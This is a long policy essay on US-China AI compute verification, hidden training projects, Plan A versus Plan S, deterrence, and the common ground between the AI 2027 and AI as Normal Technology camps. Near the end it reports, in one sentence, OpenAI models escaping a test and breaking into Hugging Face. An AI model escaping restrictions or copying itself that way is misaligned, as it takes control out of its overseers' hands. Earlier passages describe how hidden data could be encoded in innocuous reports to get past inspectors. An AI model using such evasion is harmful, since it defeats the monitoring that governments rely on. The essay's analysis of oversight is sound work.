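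Recomputation is one way to check declared chips. A device on the network records what goes into and comes out of them, and a trusted computer repeats a random sample of the work to see whether the results match. Suppose inspectors repeat one job in a thousand, and a secret training run consists of 10,000 jobs. The chance of missing all of them is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. Inspectors therefore need to repeat only a small fraction of the work, as long as the recording is complete and the data centre's owner cannot predict which jobs they will choose.

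The engineering firm Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot of such a system on one rack of Nvidia H200s. In the scenario, computing power reaches the equivalent of about 200 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip, by the start of 2029. A successful pilot would show that the method works on real hardware, but not how well it resists a hostile government that controls the building.

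Estimates of how long the rest would take vary. Alexander says the technology could be ready in one or two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, found that governments could probably verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. This conclusion is more convincing because the report made pessimistic assumptions about the technology and politics. Some agreements could rely on existing hardware, while others would require new devices in every data centre.

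That serious effort has barely started. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes equipment that governments could quickly add to existing data centres, but it is a working paper that invites disagreement from other researchers. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop of about 40 people on such systems and says the effort to build a field is just beginning. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has recommended that a consortium of government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor compute without the other side's cooperation, which would help detect undeclared chips.

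Even a well-inspected data centre could leak information through permitted messages. A researcher could, for instance, encode results in the wording of an innocent-looking report. A commenter on the announcement noted that the plan aims for 99.99% confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9% of compute, but sets no comparable limit on how much information someone could hide this way. Inspectors would need such a limit because even a small leak could include a valuable algorithm.

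### How long a hidden project would need

If China declared 98.5% of its chips and hid the other 1.5%, the hidden chips would take 1/0.015 ≈ 67 times as long as the whole stock to do the same computation. A training run that takes 100 days on all of China's chips would take more than 18 years on the hidden ones.

Better algorithms would quickly shorten that time. If efficiency kept growing about sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then after about 2.3 years (ln 67 ÷ ln 6) the hidden chips could complete an equivalent run in 100 days. *AI 2040* calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

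The difference has two causes. After 2.3 years, the project could train any model that all of China's chips could have trained when the agreement began, but it would still have to do the research that leads from there to superintelligence. AI 2040 also expects algorithms to improve much more slowly under the agreement, and the table shows how much that matters.

| Yearly gain in efficiency for the hidden project | Years to make up a 67-fold shortage of chips |
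|---|---|
| 6 times (the recent rate) | 2.3 |
| 3.3 times (recent rate, with 67% of the gains leaking) | 3.5 |
| 1.8 times (half the recent pace, with 67% leaking) | 7.0 |
| 1.5 times | 10.4 |

AI 2040 very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would reach secret projects if almost all research were public, 47% if governments published only edited reports, and 14% if researchers had to live inside the data centre without outside contact. The table applies these shares to each year's proportional gain and ignores anything the secret project discovers for itself. The overall pace of progress matters more than leaks. Complete openness would still allow about a decade if governments slowed algorithmic progress enough, but moderate secrecy would not if progress continued at its recent rate.

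AI 2040 accepts the leaks because it treats bad regulation as a greater worry than secret projects. Public research lets outside experts check a company's safety case and makes a hidden loyalty in a model easier to discover. It should also weaken the incentive to find better algorithms, since competitors could copy them at once. But one commenter reports that Dean, in a podcast interview, accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation.

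Another commenter doubts that regulators could enforce such rules. In his example, a lenient regulator approves an Indian company's training data, and the company releases a model that is subtly smarter than its rivals. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time it raises the issue, European and American companies have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over a slightly better chatbot. He thinks the rules could slow progress by a factor of two at most. By the table's estimate, a secret project would then take about seven years to match the original stock of chips.

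The project's research could take much longer than that. One reader asked why a secret project would need ten years for work that would have taken the leading companies about one. The authors answered that the project would have computing power equal to about 500,000 H100s, while the world would have about 200 million, half of them used for AI research. In Tadepalli's formula from the debate over Anthropic, research speed is proportional to compute^0.45 if labour stays the same. With 1/200 of the research compute of the rest of the world, the project would work about 11 times more slowly (200^0.45), which is close to the authors' result.

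However, the authors estimate that the gap between the project and a single leading company is only about 30 times. By the same formula, the project would be 4.6 times slower than the company, so it would take less than five years to do a year of the company's research. A realistic slowdown would be larger, because AI researchers also need chips and the project would have fewer of them. The authors assume that monitoring stops the project from secretly using commercial AIs for its research, and that nobody steals the weights of a model near the frontier, which they admit would greatly speed up a secret project.

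Overall, AI 2040 gives a secret project about a 10% chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. That estimate is plausible if governments can both slow algorithmic progress and protect model weights. If they fail at either, locating 98.5% of the chips doesn't guarantee a decade before a secret project reaches that level.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that China would have reason to cheat even with such a small chance of success, because the agreement would slow America in any case. The agreement would slow China's permitted research too, but a secret project might still seem to take little extra effort. Deterrence would depend on the consequences of getting caught, so AI 2040's estimate of the chance of success matters less than whether America would respond to the discovery of an illegal data centre.

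### How the two countries would settle disputes

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* gives the most detailed criticism of the agreement itself. It approves of the proposals to make research public and to narrow the gap between the AI that companies use internally and the AI they sell. But it objects that the scenario explains in detail how each country could see and destroy the other's chips, while barely explaining how the two countries would decide what to allow.

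He quotes an example from the scenario's account of 2031. A Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let an AI pick up new skills while people use it. Chinese regulators consider this acceptable. American experts want to ban it because they base their safety cases on tests done before release, and a model that kept learning could change after those tests. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts one too.

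The critic compares this unfavourably with the World Trade Organization, whose procedures are supposed to let countries settle disputes on some basis other than relative power. Without such a procedure, a government might hesitate to let a growing share of its economy depend on chips that a rival could destroy. It would also be hard to judge when to use the weapon. Radar can detect incoming nuclear missiles, but experts would often disagree about whether an AI experiment was dangerous. China might also destroy everyone's chips for an unrelated reason, for example if its own economy depended on them less.

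One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure. He thinks public research and mutual deterrence would improve on the present even if countries had to handle each dispute as it arose. That may be true once the agreement exists, but the critic's objection also applies to getting governments to sign it. Governments could reduce the problem by agreeing on smaller penalties, such as cutting the power to one data centre while a joint panel examines an experiment. Neither side would then have to choose between accepting a violation and destroying a large part of both economies.

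### Whether China and the United States would sign

The same critic doubts that China would think it needs an agreement. He puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and lists industries in which China is ahead, including batteries, industrial robots and electricity. Chinese leaders might expect to catch up, or might not believe that a lead of a few months could be decisive. Kimi K3, which nearly matched the best American models in July, gives them some reason for confidence.

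The author who replied accepted that this would weaken the argument about China, but thought it would give the United States more reason to sign. Agreement is still not easy, because the leading country has less to gain from a tie than the country that is behind. The plan works best if both governments are unsure who will win and fear losing control of the technology. Export controls complicate this by making China more interested in a tie and the United States more confident of winning.

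The interests of China's leaders may also differ from those of the country. A commenter on the announcement noted that the agreement could make ordinary Chinese citizens much richer while reducing the power of Xi and those around him. The commenter added that the scenario distinguishes between the interests of different American leaders but not between those of different Chinese leaders. Another commenter replied that losing the race to superintelligence would be more dangerous for China's leaders than signing. That danger doesn't give them a good reason to sign unless they already believe that superintelligence is close.

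American politics poses similar problems. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that a government convinced of the danger would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them private. Another expects the stock market to crash when the agreement is announced. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that how American government would change during the scenario is especially uncertain. This is a large gap, since the plan assumes American leaders make only good decisions, and a real president would have to defend the agreement against companies and voters who lose money.

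### Surveillance and central planning

Most advanced AI would run in inspected data centres, which worries the critic of the agreement. He notes that optical taps would let governments see people's conversations with AI, and that people may by then use AI for nearly all their business and political work. Some companies promise to keep no record of a user's requests, a policy known as zero data retention. By his account, the plan guarantees this policy only for computing power equal to 100,000 H100s worldwide, while the equivalent of up to 100 billion could run without that protection. The plan would also ban new open-weight models at the frontier, so users could not avoid monitoring by running an advanced model themselves.

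In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander replies that people would not need a licence for a phone or laptop, because the plan regulates specialised chips such as the H100, which costs about $40,000. His reply addresses fears about personal devices, but not the critic's main concern, which is about the data centres that people's requests pass through.

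The author who answered the critic conceded more, saying the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban on open weights and with much more private use. He also argued that governments would have even more opportunity for surveillance in a race that left a few companies with all the best AI. Public research could reveal a political bias in a model, but it would not prevent an official from reading someone's messages. Preventing that would require a separate protection, such as a court-order requirement or encryption that lets inspectors check the computation without seeing the text.

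Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, objects more broadly that the plan commits the world to too much in advance, and compares it to central planning. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* replies that the plan would provide ten more years to study AI and try different rules before superintelligence. It also says the plan uses market methods where it can, such as tradable permits, and leaves the companies in private ownership.

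Krier and the authors have different ideas of what learning from experience means. A slower pace gives researchers more time to examine each model, but governments could not easily try a different approach after moving their chips and publishing their research methods. The authors later softened the tone of their reply and withdrew two of their complaints that Krier had misrepresented them. A commenter thought some of the remaining complaints were really disagreements about what the plan would do.

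AI 2040 and Krier also disagree about economics. In the scenario, AI produces so much wealth that a yearly payment to every citizen rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Krier doubts that the economy could grow by 50% in 2032, because a robot that can do a task in a test still has to become reliable, legal and part of a working business. AI 2040 attributes the disagreement to different expectations about how capable AI will become.

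If Krier is right, the plan loses one of its main attractions. Alexander tells people who oppose slowing down that the plan would still bring faster growth than they expect, and medical cures sooner. With ordinary growth, governments would have to ask people to accept strict controls mainly to protect against a danger that many voters doubt.

### Plan S and a longer halt

Other critics think far too much AI would be built under Plan A. AI 2040 includes an alternative, Plan S, which would ban AI research that needs large amounts of compute. Inspectors could enforce the ban by checking declarations and visiting buildings, without needing to see anyone's algorithms. AI 2040 recommends Plan A, mostly because its authors expect a ban to collapse eventually and leave the world where it started. But one author told a commenter that Plan S "might even be better".

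Some supporters of a ban would also dismantle the chip industry. A commenter proposed destroying many existing chips, the most advanced factories and the machines used in them. He estimated that if the agreement then failed, the race would take 10 to 20 years to resume, which would leave time to negotiate a new one. The proposal targets physical equipment that governments already know how to find, so it avoids the difficulty of regulating algorithms.

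The authors replied that hidden chips would become more valuable, because a secret cluster of 100,000 chips would give its owner little advantage in a world with hundreds of millions of chips but a large one in a world with almost none. They added that by 2040 the owner might also have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient. The commenter answered that chips probably last about five years, that spies would be likely to discover the project, and that a small group of smart AIs would have no robot factories or drone armies to take over, whereas under Plan A the same AIs could find them all around.

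Plan A deliberately expands the supply of chips and robots while people are still learning to align AI, so if the agreement failed in 2036, the resulting race could be faster than the one it had prevented. This is a serious objection to the plan. AI 2040 bets that the alignment research done by then would be worth the extra danger. Someone who expects that research to take several decades has good reason to prefer Plan S. One commenter would use those decades to increase human intelligence before trying to build superintelligence.

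The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is much more pessimistic about alignment, has written a treaty that resembles Plan S. It would prevent the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely, and would phase in monitoring of existing chips. MIRI's treaty sets no deadline for research to produce results, so it better suits people who think nobody knows how long alignment will take, but it would have to survive changes of government for longer.

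### Deterrence without an agreement

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a strategy that needs no treaty. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain control through superior AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly spoiling a training run at first, and eventually by bombing a data centre. They argued that the major powers are already in this position because AI projects are easy to sabotage.

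The deterrent in *AI 2040* is closely related to the earlier proposal. The main difference is that *AI 2040* would have both countries let inspectors in and build their data centres within each other's reach, so that any threat would be based on better information. Hendrycks complained in the discussion that the scenario had not credited the earlier proposal, even though he had pointed it out before publication. An author apologised and promised to add a reference.

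Without inspections, a government has to rely on spying to judge a rival's progress, so it could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. A project that depended on a new algorithm more than a huge data centre would be especially easy to miss. Sabotage could still be available long before a treaty, because it doesn't require Chinese and American leaders to agree on anything. But it could start a war, which is a strong reason to prefer the agreement if both countries would accept it.

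### Where official talks stand

The American and Chinese governments have agreed on much less than any of these plans require. The incident hotline they agreed to set up in September could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it gives neither side the right to count chips or enter a data centre.

The plan's timetable is also becoming harder to meet. The scenario puts the halt in 2029, but Lifland and colleagues now think automated researchers will probably arrive in 2027. If the inspection equipment takes even two years, it would not be ready until the end of 2028. An agreement reached sooner would probably have to begin like the scenario's six-month halt. Both countries would declare their chips, stop large-scale research and let inspectors visit the buildings while engineers developed the equipment needed to restart the research safely.

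## Where the two programs agree and where they conflict

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor and by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. It grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote the first draft. Eight months after the statement was published, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen proposed an agreement between the United States and China.

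### The joint statement

The policies shared by the two programs mostly concern what outsiders should know about AI and how far to trust it. Supporters of both agree that nobody has solved alignment. They want people to treat every system as possibly misaligned and to develop controls that would work even if it is. They also agree that no current AI should control nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions. They think developers should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should test models during and at the end of training, and the law should better protect whistleblowers and outside researchers.

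Both groups also want governments to hire experts who can test models and help organise defences that AI companies cannot set up alone. They think the spread of AI is generally good, because people benefit from the products and defenders learn to use them. They agree that a rapid, secret rise in capabilities inside a company would be dangerous, so governments should watch for one.

The call for audits goes further than the laws of California and New York, which don't require them. But the statement takes no position on open-weight models, licences or chip controls. The agreement is mainly about how to learn about dangers, with much less on how to stop them.

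The two groups' reservations narrow the agreement further. The rule against AI control of critical systems applies to current AI, and a footnote adds that the *AI 2027* authors might hand over important decisions later, once rigorous tests had shown that the AIs were aligned or adequately controlled. In *AI 2040*, people do this even with nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to remain a large part of human work. The two groups also disagree about whether safeguards other than alignment would hold against superhuman AI.

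The groups also disagree about the secret explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor think a shortage of real-world data could hold back self-improvement. But another footnote repeats their concession, from the September 2025 guide, that their whole thesis would be more likely to be wrong if AI companies achieved recursive self-improvement.

### How the shared forecasts have fared

The policy points have held up better than the forecasts that accompanied them. All five authors expected that in early 2029 the world would look basically the same as in 2025, that people would still do most jobs, and that AI would not be able to make scientific discoveries on its own.

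AI had surpassed the forecast about science by May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes a specialist who had worked on the conjecture for years and said the proof introduces a completely new construction. That month Jack Clark of Anthropic told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's meeting to expect rapid change. He explains in *Import AI 477* (2026) that AI had begun to work at the frontier of science,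 sometimes autonomously.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because computers can check proofs and the work needs no laboratory. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between such tasks and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. AI's proofs therefore don't show that it can run a research program by itself, though they are evidence against the idea that it can only recombine what people already know. Much of AI research also consists of work that a computer can score.

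The authors had also thought it possible that AI would match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. By March 2026, one important test, run by METR, had almost run out of tasks hard enough for the best models. METR rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time on 24-hour tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that a new model had already reached about 12 hours. The test had so few long tasks that the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

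Agreement on when "strong AGI" will arrive has weakened most. The statement defines strong AGI roughly as AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, only faster and cheaper, and all five authors thought it would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen only just agreed, with median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033. A year later, Lifland and colleagues thought there was about an even chance that AI of roughly this kind would arrive before 2028. If they are right, the policies both groups support have much less time to take effect than the statement implied.

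### Five measures under each forecast

The two programs conflict most over measures that change who can build or obtain powerful AI. The table compares five measures in a world where AI spreads slowly and in one where AI automates AI research.

| Measure | If AI spreads slowly | If AI research automates itself |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency duties | Give regulators and researchers evidence about harms, at a modest cost to companies | Give governments an early warning of what is happening inside a company |
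| Cyber and biological defences | Prevent ordinary attacks and accidents as well as those that involve AI | Limit early misuse, but may fail against AI far more capable than the defenders |
| Open weights | Add competition, help outside research and give defenders better tools | Give many more groups AI that can improve itself, and nobody can recall it |
| Licensing | Protects large companies from competitors and delays useful products | Lets a government stop a dangerous model before a company uses it |
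| Chip controls | Cost exporters sales and do little to prevent misuse | Slow rival countries' research, but help safety only if the leader uses the time well |

Transparency helps whether AI turns out to be a normal technology or sets off an intelligence explosion, but the two groups would use it differently. Narayanan and Kapoor want evidence that could settle disputes about risk. Larsen and Dean want audited compute reports partly so that governments can cap capabilities research. Opponents of a cap might therefore resist the reports, even if the reports would be useful without one.

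Publishing some details in the reports might speed up the automated research that governments want to watch. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic redacted METR's best evidence on automated research, supposedly because it could help other companies develop similar techniques. The joint statement largely avoids this problem by asking companies to publish capability trends, safety methods and incidents. A regulator could see the more sensitive details in confidence.

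Defences also help whether AI develops as a normal technology or through an intelligence explosion, but they become weaker as AI improves. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because restricting dangerous materials stops an attacker whichever tool provided the instructions. That holds while the attacker is a person who needs a supplier, but it is less certain if the attacker is an AI that could find a way around the restrictions.

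Chip controls are hard to classify as a point of agreement or conflict because even people who expect an intelligence explosion disagree about the purpose of a US lead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and worse algorithms to steal. If so, a domestic limit could achieve some of what export controls are meant to achieve, though less as Chinese companies came to rely more on their own discoveries.

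### Why open weights and licences reverse their effect

Open weights increase the number of groups with powerful AI, and licences reduce it. Whether a larger number is safer depends on how far the damage spreads when one group fails.

Suppose each AI developer independently has a 2% chance of a serious failure each year. The chance of at least one failure in a year is about 6% with three developers (1 − 0.98³) and about 45% with 30 (1 − 0.98³⁰). If a failure harms only the developer's own customers, 30 equal developers are still safer than three, because each failure reaches a thirtieth of users instead of a third. The average number of people harmed stays the same, and no single flaw can affect everyone. But if one failure can harm the whole world, as a misaligned superintelligence might, having 30 developers instead of three makes the disaster nearly eight times as likely.

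A compromise between the programs can combine the disadvantages of both. For example, a weak licence that any company with good lawyers can get would keep start-ups without such lawyers out of the market, but would still be granted to a large company with a dangerous model. The public would suffer most of the harm that Narayanan and Kapoor fear and get little of the protection that the AI Futures Project wants.

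In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported that the AI industry and the Trump administration might soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms police themselves under federal supervision. Such a body could draw on the companies' expertise and might act faster than a new agency, but it could also write rules that suited its largest members. On the intelligence-explosion view, that risk would be worth taking only if the body could stop one of those members from using its best model.

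### Whether a middle ground exists

Narayanan and Kapoor make the stronger claim in their guide that it is hard even to hold a position between theirs and that of *AI 2027*. They regard the two as complete worldviews with different accounts of cause and effect, so anyone who mixes them may end up with an inconsistent "hodgepodge". They also say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong.

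A good reply in the same guide is that the view's economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can accept one set and doubt the other. Derek Thompson did this when he agreed that AI was a normal technology for the economy so far but not for safety. Someone could believe without contradiction that offices will change slowly and that a laboratory could lose control of a model next year.

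By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor had stopped using a single line to describe the debate. With Rishi Bommasani, they founded a research organisation called STABL and explained its outlook with a two-axis chart. One axis shows how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the obstacles outside the laboratory. Kapoor and colleagues place STABL high on both. They place many AI executives high only on the first, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who also concentrate on the speed of AI progress.

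Legislators need even less agreement, because they can vote on measures without settling which theory is right. The most promising compromises impose a small burden if AI research stays mostly human and a larger one if it doesn't. Pacing could work this way. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes it as speeding up when security and resilience are good enough and slowing down when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions. He warns that nobody yet knows what this would mean in practice, which lets supporters promise benefits that might never appear.

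Amodei's proposed waiting period is more definite. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a company trained such a model every 120 days, it could use its newest model for research 88% of the time (106/120) with a 14-day wait, but only 25% of the time (30/120) with a 90-day wait. Neither wait slows research much if AI adds little to it, but the longer wait is a serious restriction if AI does most of the research.

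Some sceptics are open to related rules. Ben Lorica thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and prefers to regulate AI by sector. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) doubts that a ban on recursive self-improvement could work without a clear definition, since a coding agent that improves a training pipeline might or might not count. He finds it more practical, at least in principle, to require companies to evaluate internal models before using them to develop successors, though he asks who would set the criteria. A waiting period for every new frontier model avoids part of the definition problem, but the law would still have to define a frontier model.

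### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Some measures would help in one world and do harm in the other, so a government has to decide which world to prepare for. The usual method is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the policy with the best total. Suppose a licensing law would certainly do society 1 unit of harm, and would halve the probability *p* of a catastrophe that would do 1,000 units of harm. The law is worth having if 0.5 × *p* × 1,000 is greater than 1, so *p* has to exceed 0.2%. A forecaster who puts *p* at 2% would support the law, and one who puts it at 0.02% would oppose it.

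Narayanan and Kapoor object that estimates of AI risk often differ by this much, and that nobody has a sound way to choose between them. They argue that a useful probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker, and that AI catastrophe has neither. The other numbers are doubtful too. People who care about all future generations may count extinction as an almost unlimited loss. And if licensing made society more fragile, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe it would, the law might raise *p* instead of halving it.

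The AI Futures Project replies with the example of nuclear war, which "AI as Normal Technology" treats as a more ordinary kind of risk. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for the chance of nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in such a war. Governments prepare for nuclear war anyway. The group admits that AI is harder to forecast but considers this a difference of degree.

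Narayanan and Kapoor compare the danger of misaligned AI to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements reduced the uncertainty, and they hope that research can do the same for AI. But the astronomers had about seven years before the possible impact and knew which observations would settle the question. Nobody knows when research on misalignment will give an answer, or whether that will be before AI companies automate their research.

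In his November essay, Amodei offers a different objection to relying on one probability of disaster, which is that the risk depends on what developers and governments do. An estimate of how much a measure would change the risk is therefore more useful to a legislator. That is no easier to estimate, but experiments on safeguards can provide some evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a single estimate should not decide a policy, but they don't show that governments can avoid judging how likely a danger is. A legislator who votes against the law in the example acts as if *p* were below 0.2% or the law would not work. Narayanan and Kapoor also make such a judgement when they call their forecast the "median outcome", since a median is the point with half the probability on either side.

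### Restrictions that reasonable people could reject

Narayanan and Kapoor judge policies by their tests of legitimacy and robustness rather than by probabilities. Funding better defences easily passes the legitimacy test, but requiring a licence to train a model may fail it, because the requirement restricts people on the basis of beliefs they could reasonably reject.

A law that much of the expert community considers illegitimate may not pass, or may not last. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the fight over California's 2024 safety bill united companies protecting their interests with scholars who thought the state was exceeding its authority without a convincing reason.

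The test is weaker as a rule about danger because it applies only to what the state does. A company that trains a system it may be unable to control also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it and could reasonably object. Normally the state can wait for harm and then make the company pay. But a court cannot repair irreversible harm, and if the state waits for agreement before acting, the company can go ahead in the meantime.

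Enforcement could itself cause serious harm. In a July 2026 discussion of *AI 2040* on Astral Codex Ten, one reader argued that slowing AI down unnecessarily would prolong problems that society already lives with by a few years. Another replied that this assumed a harmless enforcement agency, and asked whether armed officers hunting for illegal data centres would avoid raiding innocent people. A third noted that a halt a decade earlier would have prevented AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. These drawbacks are good reasons for narrow powers and independent courts, but they would outweigh the risk of an irreversible disaster only if the disaster were very unlikely.

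### Whether robustness assumes there will be time

Transparency and better defences are robust policies because they would do no harm even if the forecast behind them proved wrong. Open weights could do harm in that case, so Narayanan and Kapoor tell governments to stay ready to change policy.

That advice assumes that a warning will come in time for a government to act on it. The history of mining and meatpacking supports this assumption. People died during what Thompson calls a period of "safety chaos", but the country survived and passed better laws, which might not be possible after an intelligence explosion.

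One sceptic in the Astral Codex Ten discussion promised to support some international limits if AI pushed annual economic growth above 10% or unemployment above 20%, from 2.1% and 4.2% at the time. His offer is fairer than a vague promise to reconsider, but the economic signs could come far too late. The first official growth estimate for a quarter appears about a month after the quarter ends, so a change at the start of a quarter takes about four months to show up. At the pace *AI 2027* describes for September 2027, a company would make a year of ordinary algorithmic progress every 7.3 days, or about 16 years of progress in those four months.

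He also named a sign that could appear sooner, an AI agent escaping its restrictions and secretly copying itself to other systems. OpenAI's models did at least part of this in July, when they escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face.

Leaving AI companies unrestricted is not robust either, since it could be disastrous if self-improvement is fast. If licensing and its absence could each do harm, depending on whether self-improvement is fast, a government cannot use robustness to choose between them. It then has to consider how likely fast self-improvement is and which mistake it could correct. This favours restrictions that expire unless renewed, rather than irreversible steps such as an open release.

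When it supports restrictions, the AI Futures Project similarly assumes that governments would later give up their new powers if AI proved normal, but they might not. Some effects of a restriction can also outlast it, such as the growth of a foreign chip industry in response to export controls. These are serious harms, though people could still reduce them.

Scott Alexander admits that the speed of AI self-improvement is one of the largest gaps in his own forecasts. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he says that it could fizzle out for lack of compute or "go vertical", and that he doubts anyone knows which. A government that doesn't know either can shorten the time it would need to respond. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a "Freedom of Action" strategy from the research organisation RAND, under which the government would spend money now on tracking where compute is, technology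 for verifying agreements, expert regulators and emergency plans. Most of this would be useful under either forecast. But RAND also wants to secure American advantage, and preparing for that could make China less willing to slow down.

In their joint statement, the two groups promised to work on measurements that would show early which forecast was coming true. STABL now plans to repeat its tests of open-ended AI research as models improve. The testers would also need results from models in internal use to catch the most important change. Auditors could provide those results if they examined models during training, as both groups recommend.
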